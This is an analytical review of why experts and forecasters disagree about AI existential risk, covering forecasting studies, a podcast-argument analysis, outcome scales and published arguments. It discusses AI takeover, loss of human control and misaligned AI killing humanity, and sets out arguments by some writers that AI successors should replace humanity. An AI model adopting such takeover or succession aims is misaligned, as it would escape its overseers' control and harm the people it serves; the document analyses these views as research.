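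| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| If the answer is no | about 0.20% | 19.4% | about 19 points |

The institute weighted the two answers by how likely the pair thought each was, and expected the gap to shrink by only 5%, to about 21.5 points. Most of the narrowing would come from Yael worrying less if the answer was no. So even one of the strongest questions explained very little of the disagreement.

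A sceptic who is confident that AI won't cause a catastrophe expects to learn little from any question, however well the researchers choose it. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If she now puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, she can't think there is more than a 10% chance of evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

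The groups also disagreed about how much an event would change the risk if it happened. The median participant in each group gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. With such a solution, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%.

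Participants within each group also disagreed about rapid economic growth. Ten of the 22 thought catastrophe would be more likely if global output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four thought such growth would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

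For both the sceptics and the concerned group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics looked to superforecasters, and the concerned group looked to alignment researchers. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the possibility of leading alignment researchers becoming much less worried said it wouldn't affect their forecasts at all.

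Rosenberg and colleagues connect this to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. They started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. These differences concern how to reason about an unfamiliar future and don't depend on how bad extinction would be.

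### Other bad outcomes and a longer horizon

One participant suggested asking about more than existential catastrophe, so the institute added a survey on a wider set of bad outcomes lasting until 3023. These outcomes, all caused by AI, included extinction, a fall in the human population to below half its 2023 level, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Event | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
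|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of the wider set, before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one of the wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| At least one of the wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At least one of the wider set over the whole thousand years | 30% | 40% |

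The figures for the three periods don't add up to the total because each is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the groups agree more over longer periods and about a broader range of harms. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also emphasised that some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

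The longer horizon and the wider set of outcomes had different effects, though. With the deadline still at 2100, the wider set brought the two groups' medians closer in ratio, from about 170 to 1 to less than 5 to 1, but widened the difference between them from about 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the horizon to a thousand years then brought them closer on both measures, reducing the difference to 10 points.

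Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups were confident that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics expected robots to lag behind software and some important tasks to still need people, and they thought society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

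### Taking podcast interviews apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what people had already said in public. Unlike an adversarial collaboration, this doesn't require willing opponents to give months of their time. They used almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. They treated each argument as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and sorted the premises into five types.

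| Type of premise | What it claims | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Nobody has kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | One thing produces or prevents another | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks by other AIs |
| Definitional | What a word covers | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science |
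| Evaluative | Something is good, bad or desirable | Human company is preferable to an AI's |

Language models first summarised what each guest had said about AI and its risks. From the summaries they extracted conclusions and premises, including implicit premises that the argument needed to make sense. They then sorted the conclusions by topic and labelled each one optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, worked separately on each task, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their answers and produced the final version.

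The models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, even if the two had never met. They judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for conflicting premises, which the researchers call *divergences*. A *root divergence* is one that doesn't depend on another. Suppose two guests disagree about whether engineers will have time to test AI safeguards, but only because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Resolving the second disagreement would also resolve the first, so only the second is a root.

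Two doctoral students checked part of this work. They extracted the arguments from 30 summaries themselves and compared their results with the models'. In the first round, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of the models' 109 chains. After the researchers produced a new set in June 2026, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. This is reassuring about the extraction, but the students worked from summaries that language models had written, both rounds used the same 30, and the check didn't cover the later judgements about which divergences were evaluative and which were roots.

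The analysis of existential risk covered 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, which formed 9,182 pairs after the researchers removed pairs from the same speaker. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. Koçak and colleagues then compared how often each type of root divergence occurred with how often they would expect it if every type of premise were equally likely to cause a clash. For instance, if a sixth of the premises in two chains were evaluative, about a sixth of the divergences should be too.

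| Type | Expected share | Actual share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal beliefs and forecasts made up nearly two-thirds of the roots of disagreement, and evaluations about one in nine. Definitions made up most of the rest. The shortfall in evaluations is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, which allows for the same conclusions appearing in many pairs, runs from 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points. In the debate about jobs, evaluations made up only 6.7% of the roots, while forecasts made up nearly half.

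The results were different for the debate about AI companions, which the paper calls "S-risk", meaning risk to *social relationships*. Researchers who study long-run risks normally use that term for the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. Evaluations made up 33.4% of all divergences in this debate, against an expected 25.6%. Only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions were available, and the interval for the difference runs from 4.8 points below the expected share to 20.6 above it, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Causal beliefs were still the most common root of divergence.

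An example from this debate shows that the method can detect a dispute about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was concerned about AI in human relationships because he thinks real human interaction is preferable, but he didn't contest the reductions in loneliness she described. The models traced all the disagreements between the two to evaluations, in particular whether AI can offer the same value as another person.

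### LeCun against Yampolskiy

As their main example for existential risk, the researchers compare two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and can be managed through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine.

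The models identified seven disagreements, three of which underlie the others. The first is over forecasts. LeCun expects AI to become more intelligent in small steps, with engineers adding safeguards along the way, while Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people. The second is causal. LeCun thinks people can use good AI systems against any that go rogue, but Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster leaves no second chance. The third is factual and concerns history. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that we can't rely on this pattern when the first failure is final.

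The other four disagreements depend on forecasts of how AI will develop. They include whether engineers can make AI reliably obedient and whether better AI systems are also safer. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it over decades. If he and Yampolskiy agreed about how AI will develop, they would presumably also agree about whether the turbojet is a good comparison.

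This map of their argument is useful, and every root disagreement on it is empirical. Koçak and colleagues also conclude that the two men don't disagree about values, because both consider extinction unacceptable. That is very probably true, but the two chains of premises don't show it. Of their 23 premises, 12 are factual, seven are causal, three are forecasts and one is a definition. No premise, stated or implicit, is evaluative, so the expected share of evaluative divergences for this pair was zero before the comparison began.

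LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions also leave out values. LeCun's is mainly about whether people can manage the dangers of AI, and Yampolskiy's is about whether they can keep control of it. Someone who wanted AI systems to escape human control could accept every step of Yampolskiy's argument and be pleased.

### What a fixed outcome leaves out

The adversarial collaboration excluded values earlier, when the institute defined the event. Like the death counts in the institute's tournament, that definition covers both futures in which humans are gone and leaves out benevolent AI rule. Two participants could therefore give identical forecasts even if one would welcome conscious AI successors and the other would consider them the worst possible outcome.

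If participants followed the definition, a difference in values can't explain why one group said 0.12% and the other 20%, so the study is strong evidence of an empirical disagreement. But for the same reason, the study can't show that the groups agreed about values.

The search for cruxes had the same limitation. The institute scored each question by how far the answer would move a participant's probability of the fixed event. Learning that AI successors would be conscious might completely change someone's view of whether human extinction would be a catastrophe, but it would have scored zero if it left their probability of extinction unchanged. The institute set out to test four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement with the other side's arguments, different short-term expectations, different long-term expectations and broader differences in worldview. None of the four was that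 the groups valued futures differently.

Adding population loss and low well-being only partly helped, because the researchers still decided which outcomes to count as bad and measured all of them by what happens to humans. Benevolent AI rule did not count as bad as long as enough people survived and were reasonably satisfied with their lives.

Even so, there were a few signs of other disagreements. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so by moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". This reduced the measured gap, although the participant might have found a takeover just as alarming. Some participants also said it wouldn't necessarily be bad for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. The dates of 2045 and 2450 are therefore forecasts of an event that not all participants considered bad.

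Sceptics mentioned another hard-to-classify future, in which humans and AI gradually merge, and thought it might not fit the institute's questions. Two people could agree on exactly how the merger would happen, yet disagree about whether the resulting beings were still human, which is a matter of definition, and about whether anything valuable had been lost.

Koçak and colleagues compared only optimists with pessimists, though they did not fix a single outcome. They made 9,182 comparisons between the two sides. Comparing conclusions within each side would have added 9,306, counting pairs by the same speaker: 5,565 among the 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 3,741 among the 87 optimistic ones. The method would not compare a pessimist who fears that AI will kill everyone with one who fears that it will keep everyone comfortable and powerless. Nor would it compare two optimists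 like Ann and Bob, who both favoured launching an AI system, Ann because she expected humans to stay in charge and Bob because he hoped they wouldn't.

The requirement that conclusions contradict each other can remove more such cases. A pessimist might conclude that AI systems will probably replace humanity this century, and an optimist that conscious successors would be worthy heirs. One person could believe both, so this wouldn't count as a disagreement, even if the pessimist considers replacement an atrocity. The optimist's conclusion could count as one side of a disagreement only if someone else had explicitly concluded that replacement would be bad. Some writers and podcast guests welcome AI successors, so the study could have found such disputes, but its results depend on who appeared on the podcast and what Fridman asked them.

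### Values that nobody stated

Guests left their value judgments unstated more often than their factual claims or forecasts. In the whole collection, the models classified 42.5% of evaluative premises as implicit, compared with about 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts. For example, a guest who says that AI could wipe out humanity doesn't usually explain why that would be bad. Koçak and colleagues suggest that people leave out evaluations because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that these are obvious or widely accepted.

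The researchers anticipated the objection that they might have mistaken silence for agreement, and they offer two defences. One is that the models filled in unstated premises on the assumption that each speaker meant the argument to be coherent. This should work well when an argument has an obvious gap. For example, if a guest says that AI may cause extinction and that laboratories should therefore slow down, a model can reasonably add the premise that extinction would be bad.

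But that premise hides the differences that matter for AI succession. The guest may object to extinction because people would die, because humanity would lose its future, or because she thinks the machines left behind would feel nothing. If each of these reasons would make her argument coherent, a model can't determine which one she has in mind, and the broad premise it adds will usually match the one it adds for the next guest. The earlier summaries may also have removed useful clues, because the researchers instructed the models to keep a guest's philosophical or ethical beliefs only if she had used them to support a view about AI.

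The other defence is that the Forecasting Research Institute independently reached the same conclusion, in a project where opponents talked for weeks and could have raised their values. The two studies do support each other on the importance of forecasts and causal beliefs. But the project is weak evidence about values, because participants were asked to explain why their probabilities of extinction or collapse differed, a task that mostly excluded values from the start.

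Disagreements over how good or bad a future would be must make up less than 11.1% of the roots that the models found, because "evaluative" also covers judgements about actions, and some that aren't about the future at all. The investor Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, for example, counts as evaluative, although it is about standards of evidence. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* called this kind of premise "moral", which describes it less well. It isn't known how many more such disagreements the models would have found among unstated values and the pairs they didn't compare.

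Even a perfect count of divergences wouldn't show which kind matters more, because one difference in values can outweigh a very large difference in probability. A sceptic might give extinction a 0.12% chance but count the loss of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's conservative estimate. Her expected loss would be 0.0012 × 10¹⁶, or 12 trillion lives. A concerned forecaster who gives extinction a 20% chance but counts only the eight billion people alive today would expect to lose 1.6 billion. The sceptic's expected loss would be 7,500 times greater than the forecaster's, even though her probability is about 170 times lower.

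Several sceptics in the collaboration were worried about the risks they considered unlikely. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying the same way they would to a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

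## Outcome scales and polls on forums and social media

A few researchers have voluntarily graded possible futures in forum posts and comments, which neither the adversarial collaboration nor the podcast study asked anyone to do. They are a small group who mostly read the same websites, so their answers can't show how common a view is. But they often explain what they count as good, and these explanations show how differences in values affect probability estimates.

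### Seven steps from utopia to dystopia

The most detailed scale comes from *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022). Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, and his colleague Rob Bensinger devised many of the categories. The scale grades futures by what becomes of the reachable universe, meaning everything a civilisation from Earth could settle before cosmic expansion or the defended borders of aliens stopped it.

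| Step | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | The future realises at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak utopia | It loses more than that, but is at least as good as a reachable universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty good | Worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
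| Unconscious meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of strong dystopia |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Bensinger asked Soares how likely each step was, depending on who or what ends up shaping the future. Humans might solve the alignment problem and use superintelligence to get what they would ideally want, or they might somehow never build advanced AI at all. A random alien species with its own aligned superintelligence might take over tomorrow. Or humans might build a misaligned superintelligence, one that doesn't aim at what they would ideally want. Soares answered in odds, which convert to these percentages:

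| Step | Humans with aligned AI | Unaided humans | Aliens with aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | nearly 100% | 3% | 1% | under 0.5% |
| Weak utopia | under 0.5% | 15% | 1% | under 0.5% |
| Pretty good | under 0.5% | 21% | 43% | under 0.5% |
| Conscious meh | under 0.5% | 15% | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious meh | under 0.5% | 42% | 27% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia | under 0.5% | 3% | 5% | under 0.5% |
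| Strong dystopia | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

He called the numbers very rough and unstable, and said he gave them only because they are more informative than words like "unlikely".

Soares's figures for unaided humans mostly reflect a forecast about aliens, rather than a low opinion of what people could achieve without AI. He gave humans without superintelligence a 20% chance of keeping control of the reachable universe. He gave a 50% chance that aliens would overpower them and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would. Of the 42% for unconscious meh, 27 points come from the alien-built AI, about 14 from the aliens and about one from humans themselves. If nobody interfered, he thought humans would have an 82% chance of reaching at least weak utopia. Someone who thinks humanity is alone in the universe could therefore share all his values and give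 very different figures.

The definitions also contain a value judgement about size. Suppose human-led flourishing never spreads beyond Earth. However happy its people are, their total wellbeing is tiny compared with a universe full of fairly happy lives. Anyone who adds up wellbeing would have to rate this future below "pretty good", probably as "conscious meh". Someone who judges a future by how well its inhabitants live would want to rate it near the top, but the definitions don't allow that.

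### How much depends on consciousness

Soares believes that machines can be people, and he does not object to them inheriting the universe. He hopes for a future full of minds very unlike human ones. But he expects misaligned AI to be a disaster because he thinks it would kill everyone and then fill the universe with something dull and worthless, such as endless copies of a tiny molecular shape.

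His forecast about consciousness is central to this. He thinks human consciousness is something of an accident of evolution, and that a system can be extremely good at steering the world without it. If people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, he would be about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of them were conscious. In a footnote he explains that he expects almost none to be conscious, rather than an occasional one, but isn't sure this view is right. If consciousness turned out to be common in such systems, he could see more cases in which misaligned AI produced good outcomes.

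Much of his disagreement with successionists could be empirical. Both might welcome conscious AI successors to some degree but disagree about how likely the successors are to be conscious. A successionist who reads only his conclusion, that misaligned AI has a 90% chance of leaving an unconscious and nearly worthless universe, might think they disagree about values.

Soares also values things other than consciousness. He guesses that the most common kind of advanced alien has no feelings but still does something worthwhile with its galaxies. He thinks people might decide on reflection that they strongly prefer a universe of such creatures to an empty one. Much of the 43% he gives to "pretty good" for aliens is therefore probably for civilisations that experience nothing. Someone who values only experience could accept his forecast about aliens and still rate those civilisations lower, as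 "unconscious meh".

### What readers objected to

Readers could give their own probabilities before looking at Soares's. For misaligned AI, one commenter gave 10% to conscious meh, 60% to unconscious meh and 30% to weak dystopia. The commenter had split the last two almost evenly before adjusting for other people's opinions. Soares had given weak dystopia less than 0.5%.

The reader argued that developers often train AI on goals that mean something to people but aren't what people really want, such as predicting what humans will do. By *Goodhart's law*, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises hard for it. An AI might therefore fill the universe with distorted versions of things that matter to humans, and some of these could be worse than nothing. Someone replied that far more unconscious arrangements of matter than conscious ones bear some relation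 to predicting humans, so even this kind of training would probably not produce minds that could suffer. Both sides followed the same steps but disagreed about what an AI would build, so their disagreement looks empirical.

Another commenter suggested that "misaligned AI" is bad by definition, and that superintelligence that does what people ideally want is good by definition. The objection is largely right about the aligned case, since it is hard to see how an AI that does what people would ideally want could produce a result far short of the best. Someone replying under the essay conceded that most disagreement about that case would be about words, but argued that a misaligned AI could miss its target by a little or a lot, so there is still something real to forecast.

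But the definition affects that case too. The reply counted an AI that does what humans want by luck as "aligned by default". If an AI took over and built a universe of conscious machines, a successionist whose ideal was such a universe would consider the AI aligned, so she couldn't count the result as a good outcome of misaligned AI. Someone who wanted humans to survive would call the same AI misaligned and the result a disaster. The two could agree about every event and still put the outcome in different columns of the table.

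Answers on the scale depend on whose values are used. One reader began filling in probabilities but gave up, unsure whether to judge by personal values or by some average of everyone's. Someone replied that the reader should use their own idea of what is good. Soares himself judges by what he calls cosmopolitan values, which extend to all beings that can feel, including aliens who wouldn't care about us in return. He argues that these are still human values, because no standard exists outside the minds that hold it, and that people would hold them more firmly if they knew more and had thought longer. A reader who expects humanity to reach some other conclusion after long reflection would have a different "potential value" in mind, and so would mean something different by 95% of it.

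The clearest case of values changing a probability came from a commenter who wasn't sure whether there is a limit to how good a universe can be. If total wellbeing counts and has no limit, the commenter put strong utopia below 1% for all four origins of the future, even aligned AI, because a better arrangement would nearly always be possible. If the benefit of adding more happy minds diminishes early enough, an enormous population of slightly conscious humans on heroin could come within 5% of the maximum, and the commenter would put strong utopia above 10% even if humanity built superintelligence in the default way. A single percentage from the commenter would average over these two theories of value as well as over possible events. The commenter guessed that the disagreement with Soares would shrink greatly if they compared forecasts of what would actually happen.

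### Losing control and losing lives

Paul Christiano's 2023 guesses form a rougher scale of the same kind and support several different figures for p(doom). He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most humans at 11%, which implies that a takeover would be as likely as not to leave most people alive. His 46% chance of an irreversibly damaged future includes the other 11 points, for takeovers that most people survive. Counting those takeovers as irreversible damage is a value judgement, and someone who saw benevolent AI rule as a good outcome might subtract some of those points without disputing any of his forecasts.

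He again distinguished loss of control from mass death in September 2026, when he joined the board and safety committee of OpenAI, where he had once led alignment research. Axios quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people "could die" as a result. He used "expect" for losing control but the weaker "could" for mass death, which fits his earlier view that losing control doesn't always lead to it. But the statement applies only if alignment doesn't improve, and he gave no numbers, so it doesn't show whether his estimates have risen or fallen since 2023. It also doesn't specify how bad he thinks losing control would be for survivors.

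### Pressman's kinds of doom

In 2025 John David Pressman, who writes about AI and language models, divided doom into seven outcomes, some less bad than death and others worse. He used to tell people in private that his p(doom) was 12%, but came to think the number expressed no definite belief. He thinks the word "doom" makes people hard to persuade, because someone who stops believing in one kind of doom can move their anxiety to another.

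The mildest outcome on Pressman's list is a loss of purpose. Machines become better company than people as well as better workers, and humans have to live with their own inferiority, even under benevolent AI rule. The next is disappointment, in which people who had hoped AI would end death and scarcity grow old as usual, perhaps on a small basic income. Pressman doesn't treat either as comparable to extinction, though some longtermists would if the disappointment were permanent.

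Pressman also describes a darker outcome, close to what he thinks most likely, in which the population declines over a long period. Countries with low birth rates fight wars with cheap autonomous weapons, and governments gain more by investing in machines than in people, all without superintelligence. He compares humans with American horses, which numbered about 26.5 million around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023. A similar fall would return the population of the United States to its 1906 level, which he says "isn't exactly the brink of extinction". The Forecasting Research Institute's wider set of bad outcomes would include both extinction and a worldwide fall on this scale if AI caused it, but Pressman thinks such a fall would be much less serious than extinction.

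He also considers a war in which AI systems kill everyone and then settle the universe. He calls deliberately causing this an atrocity, but if the successors were curious and had learned from human culture, he would value their civilisation at about 70% of what humanity could have achieved. He contrasts them with an AI that turns all matter into meaningless squiggles. These two futures are close to the conscious AI successors and the unconscious AI future, respectively.

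A future worth 70% of the maximum would probably count as a weak utopia on Soares and Bensinger's scale, even if it began with the killing of every human. The scale is based only on the universe's final state, so it doesn't account for wrongs done along the way. Many people would object to the label for that reason, including some who agreed that the lives of humanity's successors were excellent.

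### Two buttons

Pressman uses his 70% in an argument against pausing AI, which he presents as a choice between two buttons. The first, a thirty-year pause, carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and prevents humanity from ever industrialising again. The second, going ahead, carries a 10% chance that a successor species kills everyone and builds its 70% civilisation. He thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences should press the second.

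On these numbers, his choice has the lower expected loss, but not because of how he values the successors. If the best future is worth 1 and a humanity that can never industrialise again is worth roughly nothing in comparison, the pause has an expected loss of 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, and going ahead has an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. Even if the successors are worth nothing, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.10, which is still lower than 0.15. Someone who cares only about people alive today should also agree, since the pause kills about 14% of them in expectation and going ahead kills 10%.

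With these probabilities, Pressman and most of his critics on values should press the same button, and anyone who refuses because of the expected consequences is probably using different probabilities. The value of the successors changes the choice only when the risk from AI is higher. If the chance of a murderous successor species were 40%, the expected loss from going ahead would be 0.12 by Pressman's values, and he would still go ahead. Someone who saw no value in the successors would put the loss at 0.40 and choose the pause.

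### Where "5 to 10%" comes from

One commenter on a blog post by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked another whether they weren't angry at "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The post was about whether the future should belong to humans. The commenter gave no source for the figure.

The closest match with a stated basis comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and "maybe as high as 10%", seem to feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. Critch's essay came out in October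 2024, nine months after Alexander's post, so a commenter writing soon after the post must have found the figure elsewhere. The source may have been an earlier remark by Critch, but it is unclear who first gave the range.

Critch's own figure is a guess. Among 300 people, 1% would be three and 10% would be thirty, and a tally would have shown which was closer. He didn't ask a random sample or put the same question to everybody. People with unusual opinions about extinction may be more likely to discuss them with a researcher known for working on it, though some may keep quiet.

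The estimate has since become more precise without any new evidence. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an opinion piece arguing that utilitarians in AI companies endanger humanity, credits Critch with estimating that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because it will be morally superior. These figures could be the source of "5 to 10%", but they describe different reasons, not the ends of a range. The total would be 10% if everyone in the smaller group also belonged to the larger, and 15% if no one held both views, which is above the upper limit Critch gave in 2024. *Suicidal Compassion* also takes the 10% as evidence of utilitarian influence, but a person can think AI will be morally better than humans without believing that only total wellbeing matters.

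Even if the claim is true, AI developers may not differ from the public in this respect. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys of the public, 6% to 10% said that human extinction would be good. The comparison is rough because their question didn't mention AI successors, but it suggests that a finding of 5% to 10% among developers would be alarming mainly because of their power, not because their opinion is rare.

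Critch is concerned about that power. He gives humanity about an 85% chance of not surviving the development of AI. Of this, 35 points are for losing control of an early system and 50 are for a gradual process in which machines take over the economy until humans can no longer live in it. He expects the gradual process partly because he thinks 1% to 10% of humanity will tolerate it and will gain influence as it goes on. His forecast therefore depends on how many people find extinction acceptable, which is a factual question even though it is about their values. A proper count of successionists would be useful even to someone who only wanted to estimate probabilities.

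### Polls and the people who answer them

The meaning of a forum poll's results can depend on a single word. *Discussion Thread* introduced an Effective Altruism Forum debate on whether an extra worker or donor would do more good by preventing "our" extinction or by improving the long-run future in other ways. A footnote explained that "our" and "we" referred to intelligent life originating on Earth, not only humans. The organisers chose this definition because they thought most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and are flourishing.

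Under the poll's definition, as under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, "we" could survive even if humanity disappeared. A voter who missed the footnote would be answering a different question. The organisers' reason for the definition also combines a value judgement, that digital minds can matter, with a forecast that they will flourish. AI Frontiers reports that Nick Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes avoided the ambiguity by using "x-risk" for threats to all intelligent life from Earth and "hx-risk" for threats to humans alone.

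In the thread about Soares and Bensinger's scale, one reader warned that their own answers wouldn't be right until somebody rescaled them to add up to 100%. If someone enters 60%, 30% and 30%, the corrected figures are 50%, 25% and 25%, and a chart of the raw answers would overstate all three. Polls also tend to lose people who notice that a question is ambiguous, such as the reader who gave up over the meaning of "value", so the remaining respondents may look more united than they are.

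Polls on X, formerly Twitter, have less room for explanation. The site allows at most four options of up to 25 characters each, so a poll couldn't list all seven steps of the scale. "Conscious AIs replace us" fits, but voters would have to decide for themselves whether people die peacefully, whether the AI systems are happy, and whether any human culture survives. The experiments on extinction found that assumptions like these can change people's judgements a great deal. A reader who sees only a screenshot may not know the exact wording, who asked, or how many people voted.

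The audience can also change while a poll is open. Suppose 1,000 followers of an AI enthusiast vote on whether they would accept conscious AI successors, and 20% say yes. A critic then shares the poll, and another 1,000 people vote, but only 2% of them say yes. The result drops to 11%, although nobody has changed their mind. Combining several polls from accounts with overlapping followers would not help much, since the same people might vote in all of them.

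People make the same mistake when they judge opinion by the people they know. Under Alexander's post, one commenter said the default view in much of their social circle was that humanity may do more harm than good and should consider its own extinction. Another replied that they couldn't name anyone who saw life as suffering. Both could have been describing their friends accurately. Polls of followers and Critch's conversations with colleagues provide the same kind of evidence on a larger scale.

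Most one-question polls also don't ask voters what they expect. A vote against conscious AI successors could come from someone who objects to any replacement of humanity, or from someone who doubts that the machines would be conscious. A second question about how likely the machines are to be conscious would help tell them apart.

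## Published arguments over AI successors and other disputed futures

Polls can show that some people would accept AI successors, but essays, talks and interviews can also show how advocates defend that view. The table covers five futures that some writers call catastrophes and others don't, and separates each argument's claims about what will happen from the step that depends on the advocate's values.

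| Future | Disputed facts | What people could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| AI succession | Whether the AI systems would have experiences, and whether they would keep anything humans value | Whether an excellent civilisation without humans makes up for the loss of humanity |
| Benevolent AI rule | Whether the AI would stay benevolent, and whether people could take power back | Whether people who live well lose anything by not governing themselves |
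| Gradual disempowerment | Whether institutions would keep serving people they no longer need | Whether losing influence is a harm if nobody used force |
| Permanent halt to advanced AI | Whether a halt could last without oppression | Whether it matters that vast numbers of possible beings never exist |
| Pleasant but mediocre future | How much better the future could have been | Whether falling far short of the best is a loss if everyone is content |

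### The case for AI successors

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2025, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that power will inevitably pass to AI systems or to humans augmented by AI. He gave four reasons: no single organisation runs the world from a unified point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at human-level intelligence, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

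All four steps are factual, so they can't show that succession would be good. Patel said he agreed with all four and still didn't share Sutton's optimism. He said someone in Russia in the 1900s might have been right that things were going badly under the tsar, but he would have wanted to know what kind of change they had in mind.

Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the change. He argues that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building intelligence would complete that project. He also sees it as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Designers who understand intelligence could deliberately change it, whereas living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. He adds that humanity's record is poor, which makes him more open to change than someone who thinks the world is in good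 shape.

He also thinks people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle much, since the Nazis were human and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand them power. Whether AI systems count as part of humanity is a question of definition, and people could answer it either way without learning how those systems would behave.

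The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. He reasons that people have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations if they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves. He adds that, before too long, people may be able to create artificial creatures with any physical and psychological traits they choose.

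The argument combines a forecast that people will be able to design such creatures with a value judgement that a better life for somebody else can justify ending the human species. It also assumes that humans and their successors can't share resources. Suppose that artificial creatures get three times as much value as humans from the same resources. If humans using everything would produce a value of 1, the creatures using everything would produce 3. If humans keep 1% of the resources, the total is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, which is less than 1% lower. Someone could accept that artificial lives would be better and still prefer sharing if human survival mattered even slightly for its own sake.

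Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the goal of AI should be a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a talk in which he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have blissful experiences that humans can't imagine, he thinks people should consider letting it. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would be conscious, since consciousness would end with humanity if its successor felt nothing. The assumption is explicit in the title of Faggella's podcast interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. According to Faggella's summary, Rees thinks that losing the human species would be less tragic than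 wasting the chance to seed a far more diverse future.

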